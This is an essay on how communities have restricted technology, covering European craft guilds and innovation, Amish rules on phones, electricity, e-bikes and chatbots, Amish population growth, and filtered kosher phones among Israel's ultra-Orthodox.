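Many economists since Adam Smith, who called guilds a conspiracy against the public, have seen them mainly as a way to raise prices. Epstein argued that their main purpose was to make apprenticeship work. A new apprentice costs his master money, because he wastes materials and needs teaching. The master recovers this cost later by paying the apprentice less than his work is worth once he is trained. He cannot recover it if the apprentice leaves as soon as he knows the trade, or if another master, who has not paid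 for the training, offers him higher wages. Guilds discouraged both by fining offenders, boycotting them or refusing them membership. They also made rules to protect apprentices from masters who failed to teach them.

On this view guilds encouraged innovation largely by accident. Masters in the same trade worked close together and could see what their neighbours were doing. Journeymen carried techniques from town to town. An inventor could keep his discovery within the guild and profit from it before outsiders learned it. Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in high-quality woollens, an industry under guild control, rose by about 240 per cent between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth.

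He accepted that guilds had reason to oppose machines that replaced skilled workers, but expected them to welcome techniques that saved capital or rewarded skill. English patents seem to fit this view. Between 1660 and 1799, fewer than 20 per cent of patented inventions aimed to save labour, while more than 60 per cent aimed to save capital or improve quality. But these figures are weak evidence about guilds, because they cover only what inventors chose to patent. An inventor who feared a riot also had good reason to stress the quality of his product and not mention the jobs his invention would eliminate.

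Epstein also gives examples in which the state was more conservative than the craftsmen. Artisans in Languedoc, in southern France, devised machinery similar to the gig mill, but state cloth inspectors destroyed it in 1728. Venice's merchant rulers stopped dyers and wool weavers from cutting costs, to protect the city's reputation for quality. Francesca Trivellato's chapter in Epstein and Prak's book shows that an industry with guilds could grow in an economy better known for its decline. The glassblowers' guild of Murano, an island near Venice, had 162 masters in 1674 and more than 250 a century later, though many were by then unemployed.

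### Ogilvie's case against them

Ogilvie agrees that guild masters invented and adopted some new techniques, but argues that guilds hindered innovation overall. *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* argues that their defenders contradict themselves, because if guilds were too weak to stop inventions, they were also too weak to enforce the training that supposedly encouraged them. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because guilds might have controlled training better than technique. A guild knew who its apprentices were, but it could not easily tell from a finished cloth how a weaver had made it.

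Her evidence from Württemberg, a duchy in south-west Germany, is harder to answer. For most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, weavers' guilds there opposed mixed fabrics and new worsteds, which are light cloths of combed wool. These cloths took more skill to make, so on Epstein's account the guilds should have welcomed them. An Italian merchant came at the ruler's invitation in 1619–21 to introduce French and Dutch methods, but the guilds were so hostile that he left and refused all invitations to return. Württemberg's weavers survived English and Dutch competition because trade barriers, transport costs and political coercion preserved their markets.

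Ogilvie later assembled a database for her book *The European Guilds*. According to Jan de Vries's (2019) review of the book, the database contains 12,051 quantitative and 5,333 qualitative observations from the eleventh to the nineteenth centuries, covering the territory of 23 modern countries. Nearly half come from the Low Countries and German-speaking Europe. There are 4,919 observations on barriers to entry and 706 on innovation. The observations include events, rules and claims by interested parties, and de Vries doubts that anyone can safely add them up to reach a verdict. Those on innovation may also exaggerate the guilds' hostility to it, because bans and lawsuits left documents behind, whereas craftsmen tried to keep their improvements secret.

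Comparisons between places with and without guilds give Ogilvie a stronger argument:

- In Normandy in 1782, 85 per cent of cotton manufacturing took place in small enclaves without guilds, as did all the province's woollen, paper, glass and chemical production.
- The machines of the Industrial Revolution came into use in Birmingham, Manchester, Leeds and other English towns without guilds. The old guilded boroughs lagged behind.
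- In German-speaking Europe, English textile machinery arrived first in Saxony, where rulers had weakened the guilds, and in the Rhineland, where a manufacturer whom one state's guilds opposed could get a factory permit from the state next door.

A manufacturer with a new machine would naturally choose a town where nobody could stop him. These patterns therefore show that guilds affected where innovation happened, but not how much innovation Europe as a whole lost. A change within one place is more informative. In the 1760s the wool-weavers' guilds of Brno, now in the Czech Republic, lost their power over who could enter the trade and what technology they could use, and the town's industry began to grow immediately.

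Epstein used Dutch shipbuilding as evidence that guilds could support innovation. After 1600 much of the industry moved from the towns to the rural Zaan district, and innovation then declined sharply. Ogilvie, however, counts the Zaan among the places that did well without relying on guild privileges. Both may be right, since a shipyard can prosper for a long time by building a known design cheaply.

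De Vries is least convinced by Ogilvie's comparison of whole economies. Britain and the Low Countries had the weakest guilds and generally performed best, but they differed from the rest of Europe in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Ogilvie has a better case than Epstein where a powerful guild could keep competitors out, as in Württemberg. It is harder to show that Europe as a whole would have advanced much faster without guilds. In later work, Epstein traced how technical leadership moved from Italy to southern Germany, the Low Countries and finally Britain. Each leader eventually stagnated, but the next one inherited its techniques and improved them. The two historians disagree much less about machines like the ribbon loom. Both accept that guilds opposed labour-saving devices, and that Dutch and English producers used techniques that guilds elsewhere had resisted.

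### When would a guild give in?

Desmet, Greif and Parente built an economic model to explain why guilds that had fought machines for generations eventually stopped. In the model, craftsmen in two towns make goods by hand. A new method becomes available that has higher fixed costs but lets unskilled workers produce more per head. A guild can veto the method in its own trade and town, but has no power in the other town. It lifts the veto only if the trade can fully compensate its members for their lost wages.

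Suppose a town has 100 weavers who each earn 20 coins a year. The townspeople spend 2,000 coins a year on cloth whatever its price, so they buy more when the price falls. A labourer earns 15 coins a year. With machines, every 1,000 coins of sales requires 50 labourers, and the trade needs another 30 to build and maintain the machines.

Machines become profitable once sales exceed 1,800 coins, because at that point the trade needs 120 labourers, whose wages total 1,800. In a poorer town nobody would want the machines, so the weavers would have no reason to oppose them. At sales of 2,000 coins the machines make a profit of 50, so someone wants to install them. But a weaver who loses his craft has to work as a labourer for 15 coins, and even if he and the other 99 weavers shared the whole profit, each would get only half a coin more.

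Customers in the other town can change the weavers' answer:

| | No outside sales | Outside sales of 1,000 | Outside sales of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Labourers | 130 | 180 | 230 |
| Wages | 1,950 | 2,700 | 3,450 |
| Profit | 50 | 300 | 550 |
| Most that each former weaver can receive | 15.50 | 18.00 | 20.50 |

Once outside sales reach 1,800 coins, the trade can pay every former weaver his old income of 20 coins. When machines are profitable but outside sales are still below that level, the guild has both a reason and the power to resist.

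Growth of the town itself is not enough, because however large it grew, each former weaver could never receive as much as 20 coins. At ten times its size, the town would have 1,000 weavers and sales of 20,000 coins. The machines would make a profit of 4,550 coins, but each former weaver could still receive only 19.55.

This follows from where the money goes. Before the machines arrive, everything customers spend goes to the weavers. Afterwards the same sum has to support more people, because cheaper cloth sells in such quantities that the trade employs more workers than before. Let R be the trade's old sales and R′ its new sales, G the number of guild members, N the number of labourers and w a labourer's wage. The trade can compensate its craftsmen only if

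R′ − R ≥ w(N − G).

The extra sales must at least cover the wages of the extra workers. Since the town's own spending on cloth is fixed, all the extra sales must come from other towns.

The result depends on that assumption about spending. If cheap cloth led people to spend more on cloth in total, sales could rise without any outside customers. Desmet and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect outside competition to matter more.

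Another problem is that the outside sales take business from weavers in the other town. If that town installs machines too, it can win back its customers, and the first town may no longer have enough money to compensate anyone. The model is therefore better at explaining why a guild might give way first in one town than what happens to craftsmen everywhere.

The shearers of Wiltshire and Somerset gave up because they were losing work, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone made up their wages. Desmet and colleagues interpret compensation very broadly, to include poor relief, which helped some displaced workers, but also lobbying the government and hiring armed guards. Higher profits would help a mill owner pay for all of these and so defeat a guild, but a shearer facing armed guards has not received compensation in any ordinary sense.

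### The evidence from England

If the model is right, guild resistance should weaken as towns come within easier reach of one another's customers. Desmet and colleagues measured this proximity for English cities of at least 5,000 people. For each city, they added up the populations of the others, nearest first, until the total equalled its own, and then calculated the average distance to those people. For example, if a city of 10,000 had a neighbour of 6,000 people 10 km away and a large city 30 km away, they would count all 6,000 people in the neighbour and 4,000 in the large city, giving an average distance of 18 km.

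The average for England fell from 93 km in 1400 to 70 km in 1600, 44 km in 1700 and 21 km in 1800. About two-thirds of the fall happened before 1700, too early for factories to have caused it. Part of the later fall may reflect new, smaller cities. Average city size fell from 28,000 to 21,200 between 1750 and 1800, and it takes fewer outsiders to match a smaller city's population. The data also omit the villages, where much of England's cloth was made.

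Their patent evidence covers 38 English counties in three twenty-year periods, centred roughly on 1700, 1750 and 1800. For each county they compared the number of patents with its cities' access to people in other cities, giving nearby people more weight. Counties with better access had more patents, even after allowing for urban population and for permanent differences between counties. A broader measure of market size, which included each city's own inhabitants, had no positive effect. This matches the model's prediction that outside customers matter more than local ones.

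But patents record where an inventor worked, not where anyone used the machine, and the study has no county-by-county measure of guild resistance. Inventors may simply have gone to regions where many towns were already growing. The gig mill is better evidence that competition overcame resistance, since shearers gave up as they lost work to a neighbouring area, but it is only one case.

Desmet and colleagues also set the model so that English craftsmen began to resist on a large scale in 1600. It predicted that their resistance would end fairly close to the actual date of the Industrial Revolution. With Chinese data, the model predicted that guilds there would block machines until well into the twentieth century.

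### How guilds lost their power

English guilds declined over three centuries. Only a quarter of those that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. During the Reformation the crown took property from many of them, and afterwards it became very reluctant to grant charters to guilds outside London. Provincial guilds then depended on their town councils, whose authority stopped at the town walls. Cloth-making and metalworking grew in the countryside and in new industrial towns with no effective guilds. By the late seventeenth century, even in London, only 38 per cent of a sample of 850 merchants had joined one of the city's guilds.

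English judges had often sided with craftsmen to preserve employment. As courts and politicians increasingly favoured manufacturers during the eighteenth century, craftsmen turned to riots and machine-breaking. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 abolished the guilds' remaining trading privileges and met little serious resistance.

Ogilvie suggests several reasons why English and Dutch rulers stopped supporting guilds earlier than others did. Parliaments limited rulers' freedom to sell privileges. General taxes and public borrowing gave governments better ways to raise money. Towns competed with one another, and enough rich outsiders wanted to enter guilded trades that their objections counted. But after about 1670, as the Dutch economy stagnated, guilds in the Netherlands became more restrictive again, with the approval of their town governments.

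Elsewhere rulers tried to limit the guilds before they abolished them. The imperial trades ordinance of 1731 (*Reichshandwerksordnung* in German History in Documents and Images) repeated rules of 1548 and 1577 against excluding people because of illegitimate birth or a parent's "dishonourable" trade. The earlier rules had evidently not worked well. The ordinance also banned strikes and protests on pain of death.

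In France, Turgot tried to abolish the guilds in 1776 and failed. The revolutionary government succeeded in 1791, and tens of thousands of men and women then applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled, so the old restrictions must still have been keeping many people out. French armies later abolished guilds in the Southern and Northern Netherlands and in many of the Italian and German territories they conquered.

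Epstein denied that guilds had failed. He argued that governments seeking equal citizenship and undivided authority destroyed them from outside, and he compared their extinction to an asteroid strike. This account fits France reasonably well but England poorly, because English guilds had lost most of their power long before Parliament acted. Epstein himself noted that English apprentices were increasingly failing to complete their training in the late eighteenth century. In Germany, a law abolished the guilds in 1869. Trade unions, professional associations and public bodies took over the training of craftsmen.

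## Amish rules on technology

Unlike a craft guild, an Amish congregation makes rules only for its own members, who joined as adults. The Amish are a Christian community named after Jakob Ammann, an Anabaptist who led a reform movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Anabaptists are Protestants who baptise believers instead of infants. Almost all Amish people now live in the United States and Canada, where they dress plainly, speak a German dialect among themselves and travel by horse and buggy.

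The Amish are selective about technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013), they refuse televisions, radios and personal computers but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment. In a book quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill writes that they also turned down high schools and salaried ministers but accepted pocket calculators and the artificial insemination of cows. He calls this "negotiating with modernity".

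The Amish judge a device by its likely effect on the community. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, by the media scholar Lindsay Ems, describes three years of fieldwork and interviews with about 30 Amish leaders, who cared little about how a device worked. The standard example is the car. The Amish do not consider cars sinful, and they hire drivers for long trips. But owning a car lets a family shop, work and make friends 30 miles away, whereas relying on a horse keeps people close to their neighbours.

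*Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007) argues that the Amish choose technologies that promote humility, equality and simplicity, but that they also like ones that set them apart. The website Peaceful Societies, summarizing the article, explains that buggies look much alike and all travel at 10 or 12 miles an hour, so nobody can show off in one. On this account, buggies are also useful because they identify their drivers as Amish, now that other people have given up the horse.

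### The Ordnung

Each Amish congregation, or church district, has its own agreed rules, called the *Ordnung* (German for "order"). They cover dress and conduct as well as technology, and members almost never write them down. A district usually has 20 to 40 households and is led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. No central authority unites the districts. Customs can also vary within a district. In the Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, a woman at a Lancaster market said they differed from family to family even within her church.

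The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) that members of a district review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he controls the agenda, so he can delay a change he dislikes or ignore one that has already begun.

These meetings mostly reaffirm old customs, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. Much of the deciding happens between meetings. A district might reaffirm its ban on telephones in the house without specifying how far away a shared one must be. Someone then puts a telephone in his workshop, and over the next few months or years the others get used to it or ask him to take it out. Members also consider what neighbouring districts allow, and they can see how a device has affected their non-Amish neighbours before they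 adopt it themselves.

The rules depend on where a person uses a device and who owns it. Schools are the most restricted places, and most have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes may have a little more, and workshops more still. A builder at a distant site may use tools that his church would not allow in a shop beside his house. A shopkeeper can rent a building with electric lights but cannot install them at home. Nolt sees a consistent aim in these rules, which is to limit how far any one person can manage without the others, though outsiders often call them hypocritical. For example, someone who has to hire a driver cannot travel wherever and whenever he likes.

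Baptism makes the Ordnung binding. Young people decide in their late teens or early twenties whether to join, and those who do promise to keep the rules. A member who breaks them and will not repent can face excommunication and shunning, which may mean that relatives no longer eat at the same table with him or do business with him. Someone who leaves before baptism has broken no promise and usually escapes this. Ems says that shunning can be devastating. Its severity varies, however. The Andy Weaver Amish of Ohio apply it strictly, according to the website Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?*, and also restrict technology more tightly than most. The New Order Amish, who allow more technology, do not shun people who leave, as a former member explains in Amish Heritage's *Who are the New Order Amish?*

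Congregations have to find out who is breaking the rules. *Religion and the Family* (Choy 2015) models how the Amish community makes family members keep their obligations to each other. In the model, relatives know most about an offence but are too fond of the offender to be relied on to report it, so the community has to do its own monitoring with less information. Amish members worship in one another's homes, so they would notice a car in the yard or a power line to the roof, but they are much less likely to notice a phone in someone's pocket.

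### The telephone

Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began installing telephones at home in the early 1900s. Gossip spread over the lines and caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their service together. The church had concluded that a telephone removes gesture, dress and silence from a conversation. But people sometimes needed to call a doctor or a feed merchant, so families put up shared booths at the ends of lanes or along fences.

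Over the following decades, business owners moved their telephones closer to their shops. Many still accepted limits that a competitor would find unacceptable. Nolt found advertisements that listed the best time to call as 6.30 to 7.00 in the morning, when the owner would be standing beside an outdoor telephone.

Amish building contractors began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, when they worked on new estates that had no telephone lines yet. They reasoned that if a landline was acceptable for business, so was a mobile. Opponents objected that people took the phones home in the evening and left them on. The argument changed again when phones gained cameras, text messages and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. The Amish had already rejected the internet because they associated it with television and worldliness, and now anyone with a phone could bring it into the home.

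In 2014, an Amish businessman who had given up his mobile phone told a group of Lancaster teenagers why he opposed having one. He conceded that the internet offered nothing people had not known for thousands of years. But he said a phone with internet access let each person make choices alone and unseen, and he did not believe anyone could make good choices that way for long. His objection was as much about enforcement as morals, because a congregation cannot discuss a choice it never hears about.

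Some districts compromised by accepting mobile calls but not private ones. Nolt visited congregations in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced their mobile phones with a box that connects an old-fashioned cordless telephone to the wireless network. They could run it from a battery and carry it to a building site, but it could not send texts or show pictures, and it was hard to hide. Ems describes a similar "black-box phone" in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. Crews kept it in a plywood box, powered it from a vehicle's cigarette lighter and shared it, so everyone could hear the calls.

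Some Amish people broke the rules. Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones but did not know who owned them. By 2014 many young people in the Lancaster settlement had one, and so did a good number of their parents. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, including a minister who used a smartphone and had a Facebook account. She argues that such people are not exploiting loopholes, because families and churches discuss these exceptions and keep them within Amish values. That may be true of the leaders and entrepreneurs she interviewed, who were willing to discuss their habits with a researcher, but it is less likely to be true of teenagers who hide their phones.

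The Swartzentruber Amish, at the other extreme, are a very strict group that separated from the Old Order, the main body of Amish, in Ohio between 1913 and 1918. Those in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them.

### Electricity

Most Amish groups forbid electricity from public power lines but allow it from batteries. The distinction matters because a house on the grid can run any appliance on sale, so its owner has already made the main decision by connecting it. Without the grid, each appliance needs its own power source, such as propane for the refrigerator, naphtha gas for the lamp or a battery for the clock. The family therefore has to decide that it wants an appliance before working out how to power it.

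In Amish workshops, a diesel engine drives a compressor, and the compressed air runs saws, drills and sanders that would otherwise need electric motors. One minister told Wetmore that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television on compressed air. Because the power supply limits which machines people can use, nobody has to inspect the workshops.

An inverter, which produces the same kind of current as a wall socket, removes that limit. Some districts allow one with a diesel engine to power an adding machine or other device that a business needs. But the same current could power a television or a computer, so members again have to trust each other not to use it that way. Solar panels may be similarly hard to restrict. Amish families use them to charge batteries, run electric fences and power household appliances, and the more electricity a family can store, the less its power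 supply limits what it buys.

Computers have gone through a similar redesign. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a horse-and-buggy church, created the Classic Word Processor for the Amish and related groups. It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound, photographs or games. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells perhaps 400 a year. The machine was the main attraction at a trade show for what these communities call Plain businesses, but some congregations banned it because it was too much like a computer. A separate service lets customers exchange emails by fax. One furniture maker Ems met used it to keep buyers who had started ordering only online.

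### Electric bicycles and chatbots

Even ordinary bicycles are controversial in some settlements because they let people travel farther and faster than a horse. Mary Swander's *Electric bicycles join horse-drawn buggies in Iowa Amish communities* reported in July 2025 that a New Order bishop in Iowa had lifted his church's ban on bicycles, and that electric ones quickly followed. Electric bicycles were already common in hilly Holmes County, Ohio. Nolt told a reporter quoted in Amish America's *Ohio's Amish Country* that very few Amish people in Lancaster County rode bicycles of any kind, because refusing to do so had long been a mark of separation. Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* puts the share of Amish churches that allow electric bicycles at roughly two-thirds. That seems too high for the whole continent if electric bicycles remain rare in Lancaster,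 the largest settlement.

Some Amish people have also begun to use AI. In a May 2026 New York Magazine article, reposted by QOSHE as *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), Erik German described the Wengerds, a family in Holmes County. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had used ChatGPT to write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it did not sound like him. His congregation bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and filtered internet access.

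His relatives mainly use chatbots at work, for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. John Wengerd, 19, told German that he liked not being able to consult a chatbot in bed. Maggie Harrison Dupré notes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that nobody German interviewed had a smartphone. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, thinks fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 39,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people.

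One Amish man, Lewis Wengerd, got round the smartphone ban without breaking it. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that he needed to research an excavator for his employer, had no computer nearby, and called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. The districts that Nolt visited had managed to treat the telephone and the internet as separate questions. A chatbot that answers calls makes that harder, because any telephone, including one in a booth at the end of a lane, now gives access to much of what is online.

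### How fast the Amish are growing

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), compiled by the college's Young Center, estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026. That was 32 per cent more than the 318,390 of 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church. Growth of 32 per cent in nine years is about 3.2 per cent a year, and the doubling time is

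9 × ln 2 / ln(421,200 / 318,390) ≈ 22.3 years.

The Young Center rounds this to "about every 20 years", which fits a longer period better. The figures for 2000 and 2025 in its *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) give a doubling time of 20.7 years. Growth may have slowed recently. The population grew by about 2.5 per cent in each of the past two years, and at that rate it would take 28 years to double. But these are estimates, and a change in method can affect a single year. Last year's estimates show Holmes County losing 265 people even though it gained ten congregations.

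Almost none of the growth comes from converts. Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched 71 church directories for people who had grown up outside the Amish and related groups and then joined. They found 154 in nearly a century, according to Amish America's account of the study.

Family size and retention are enough to explain the doubling time. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimate that Amish women have just over six children each, and their figures imply that mothers are about 30 on average when they give birth. If 85 per cent of six children stay Amish, each couple leaves 5.1 Amish adults, so the population multiplies by about 2.55 in 30 years. That gives a doubling time of roughly 22 years, ignoring early deaths. The table shows the effect of changing retention while family size stays the same.

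| Children who stay | Growth in one generation | Doubling time | 1,000 people after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 per cent | 2.82 times | 20 years | 31,700 |
| 85 per cent | 2.55 times | 22 years | 22,700 |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 times | 51 years | 3,900 |
| One in three | No growth | Never | 1,000 |

### Selection among congregations

Retention varies widely among Amish groups. A fuller version of the news report about Amish diversity, reposted by MAP Ministry, gives a defection rate of less than 6 per cent for more traditional groups and about half for the children of the most progressive. If two such groups started at the same size and had equally large families, the traditional one would be about eight times as large after a century.

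Kraybill's explanation is that restrictions make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Strict groups also tend to live in more secluded places. A young person from a progressive church already lives much like the members of similar churches that allow cars, so joining one would be a small change. The sociologist Joseph Donnermeyer told The Washington Times (2012) that the Amish as a whole lived much like other rural people a century ago, but that the gap had since become much harder to cross. He thought the baptism rate was by then about as high as it could go.

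Stricter groups also seem to have more children. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* describes Matthew Conrad's study of directories covering 37,000 households in Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania. He found that the Swartzentruber Amish had the most children, whether or not the family farmed, and that clergy had larger families than other members.

Stone and colleagues reached a similar result using the US Census Bureau's yearly survey. The survey does not ask about religion, so they looked for speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the dialect most Amish use. They calculated that a woman married throughout her childbearing years would have 8.4 children if she spoke the dialect and 11.2 if she also lived on a farm without a telephone, compared with 4.1 for American women in general. The group without telephones was small, and having no telephone is only a rough sign of a strict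 church. But the women in this group showed essentially no sign of limiting how many children they had, while there was modest evidence that some women in less strict groups did.

These differences meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. First, congregations vary. Petrovich, in *More than Forty Affiliations?*, sorts them into six major affiliations, while Kraybill and two co-authors counted at least forty. Second, customs pass from parents to children, and from one congregation to the next when a district outgrows its members' houses and divides in two. Such divisions raised the number of districts in northern Indiana from 114 in 2002 to 231 in 2024, according to Amish America's *When An Amish Church Divides*. Third, some groups grow faster than others.

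Amish rules slow technology down, but selection continues, and it can favour the rules if the people who keep them leave more descendants who also keep them. Gloucester's gig mills took work from their neighbours because cloth buyers chose on price. An Amish carpenter may also lose orders to a competitor with better equipment. But if he has six children and five stay Amish, his way of life spreads even though he earns less.

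The evidence does not establish that the technology rules cause the high retention. Strict groups also differ from lax ones in seclusion, farming and shunning, and any of these might keep young people in the church. Separating the effects would require data on churches that changed one rule and kept the others.

Congregations also loosen their rules from year to year, some so much that they leave the Amish altogether. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* records that the Beachy Amish, who separated in 1927, kept plain dress but soon adopted cars and electricity. The Young Center therefore excludes them from its count of the Amish. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that several new factions have formed in Lancaster County, some of them much more progressive, and that the official Amish population there could fall significantly if any adopts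 the car. In the same year, a settlement of the strict Swartzentruber Amish in New York became one of the twelve largest Amish settlements. The future mix of Amish churches depends on whether strict groups grow faster than their members and daughter churches adopt looser rules.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Rationality*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that within a few centuries the descendants of today's Amish, ultra-Orthodox Jews and similar communities will have much more cultural influence than the descendants of today's dominant culture. These groups have grown fast, stayed separate for more than a century and survived many large changes in that time. Hanson suggests that people who want to influence the distant future should consider assimilating into them, including by adopting their belief in God. To the objection that nobody knows whether religion is what makes these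 groups succeed, he replies that people rarely know which part of a successful culture matters, which is why they evolved to copy successful cultures as a whole. It is also unclear whether the telephone rules contribute to the success of the Amish.

If the Amish population keeps doubling every 22.3 years, it will equal the present population of the United States, about 340 million, in roughly 215 years. Slate Star Codex's *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) describes such cases as a race between a minority's growth and the majority's ability to assimilate it. The blog's readers struggled to think of a minority that had become the majority this way, since most populations that replaced others did so with an army. For now, the Amish are growing comfortably faster than they are being assimilated, but they are only about one American in 800. They could not live the same way as a majority, because they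 rely on outsiders for much of what they do not do themselves.

### What the arrangement depends on

The Amish are pacifists and refuse military service. The state protects them with armed forces that other citizens pay for and staff. Unlike a Japanese lord in the 1860s, an Amish congregation never has to consider what weapons its neighbours have bought.

The Amish also need outside customers and suppliers. Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, told German that he would have to close if he could use only a fax machine and voicemail. Contractors adopted mobile phones because their customers expected answers, especially after the 2009 recession increased competition. Outsiders also make the diesel engines, batteries and solar panels that let the Amish do without the grid.

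*Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* reports that these communities have no health care providers of their own because they restrict education, but that they do use modern medicine from outside. Surgeons need schooling beyond age 14, so a society in which everyone left school at that age would have none.

The Amish need legal permission to limit their children's schooling. In 1925 Amish families in Delaware founded their first private school, and in 1937 more than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites signed a petition to Pennsylvania officials against a new school law. The dispute reached the Supreme Court from Wisconsin, which required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers refused to send theirs beyond the eighth grade, when most pupils are about 14, and a court fined each five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional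 protection of religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in another year or two of schooling. It accepted that high school would expose Amish teenagers to worldly values at a crucial age, and it gave weight to the community's long record of supporting itself.

The ruling probably helps the Amish retain members, because it keeps teenagers among Amish people during the years before they decide on baptism and leaves them with fewer qualifications for life elsewhere. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes without properly asking what the children wanted. A child who hoped to become a doctor would have to catch up on years of education after leaving home. Some members therefore give up more than others for the shared way of life, and Ems notes that the community also enforces strict gender roles.

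Exemptions have limits, particularly when a refusal affects other people. Since 2010, members of the Old Order community at Sugar Grove, Pennsylvania, have fought a requirement to connect to a municipal sewer through an electric pump, which violates their Ordnung. The sewer requirement is meant to prevent toxic runoff. *The Amish and the Environmental State* (2026) describes their court challenges as unsuccessful. In September 2026, an Amish man in Minnesota was reportedly jailed in a dispute over an electronic permit, according to CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026). As governments move more of their business online, a rule against computers could bring more Amish people into conflict with the law.

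### Is a rule that bends still a freeze?

Over a century, the Amish have moved the telephone from the end of the lane to the workshop, then into the contractor's van and later into some people's pockets. Some have since adopted bicycles, computers and chatbots. A sceptic could reasonably call this slow adoption rather than a freeze. Elizabethtown College claims only that the rules "have helped to slow the pace of social change". Some members are comfortable with that. An 18-year-old told The New York Times, in an interview that appears on Amish America, that she loved the Amish way of life, "but a bit of change is good".

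The objection is right about some devices and wrong about others. The bans on owning cars and on connecting homes to the grid are deliberate, have lasted for generations and still govern how most Amish people live. They are freezes by any ordinary standard, even though churches that lift the car ban are no longer counted as Amish. The rule against mobile phones was formally a freeze in many districts, but it did not last long in practice. When Amish people in Iowa accepted bicycles, they ended one freeze and kept the others.

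A defender might say that the Amish never meant to freeze tools, only to adjust their rules on tools to keep their community the same. This defense could excuse any change unless there is some way to tell whether the community has stayed the same. Family size has changed little. Stone and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Amish women born in the 1950s had about six children each, much the same as today, while the American fertility rate has fallen to about 1.66. A high share of Amish children also stay in the community. Work has been less stable. Among people in the directories Stone and colleagues used whose entries give the information, only a little over a third live on farms. Most of the others belong to households that have to earn a living another way, which is why so many of the arguments over telephones and computers began with a business.

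## Filtered telephones among ultra-Orthodox Jews

In the 2000s, telephone companies in Israel began assigning a separate range of numbers to phones that rabbis had approved, so anyone who sees such a number knows what kind of phone it belongs to. The numbers partly solved a problem that the rabbis shared with Amish congregations, which have no easy way to spot a smartphone in a member's pocket.

Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, follow Jewish religious law strictly and consult rabbis on many questions that other people would decide for themselves. In Israel they include Hasidim, who belong to dynasties each led by a rebbe; "Lithuanians", whose communities centre on religious academies (yeshivas); and Sephardim, whose families came mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Israel has about 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3 per cent of its population, according to Cahaner and Malach's *Annual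 Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (2025). Their population grows by about 4.2 per cent a year and at that rate doubles in 17 years, faster than the Amish population. Many men study religious texts full time, so a wife's wages are often a family's main income.

### The committee and its phone

Kosher, a term usually applied to food, means fit for use under Jewish law. Ynet's *Only kosher calls from now on* describes how representatives of different Haredi groups formed a committee to make communications kosher too. Its first success was getting the mobile company Partner to launch a blocked phone. The committee offered to certify companies' services for Haredi customers if they blocked the numbers on its blacklist. The Communications Ministry approved the arrangement in 2007.

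The basic kosher phone makes calls but has no text messages, internet, camera or games, according to *All About Kosher Numbers*, a customer guide from the provider Cellular Israel. The phone carries a mark that reads "Meushar" (approved), and its SIM card locks if a customer puts it in an ordinary phone. A single committee sets the standard for an estimated 500,000 phones, whereas each Amish district makes its own decisions, one device at a time.

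The committee also decides which numbers those phones can reach. It first blocked sex lines, but Firstpost, citing The Guardian, reports that it later blocked government welfare agencies and support centres for victims of sexual and domestic violence, because rabbis prefer to handle such cases within the community. The Forward's *Kosher Phones Block Rape Crisis Hotline* reports that ERAN, an emotional first-aid service, had to give kosher-phone users a different number that was not free to call. In Ynet's *'Kosher phone' blocks crisis hotlines*, the ministry argued in its defence that police, ambulance and other emergency numbers still worked and that people joined the service by choice.

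### How the number enforces the rule

That choice carries heavy penalties. Parents applying for a school place must give a telephone number, and the school can tell from the prefix whether the phone is approved. If it is not, the school may turn the child away. Some schools also check the handset. A 2020 photograph in The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* shows a teacher at the entrance to a Jerusalem school, holding up his phone to prove that it is certified.

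The number can matter again when the child is old enough to marry. Haredi parents commonly find a match through a matchmaker and ask around about the other family before the couple meet. An unapproved number suggests a lax household, so it can harm the marriage prospects of a son or daughter who had no say in choosing it.

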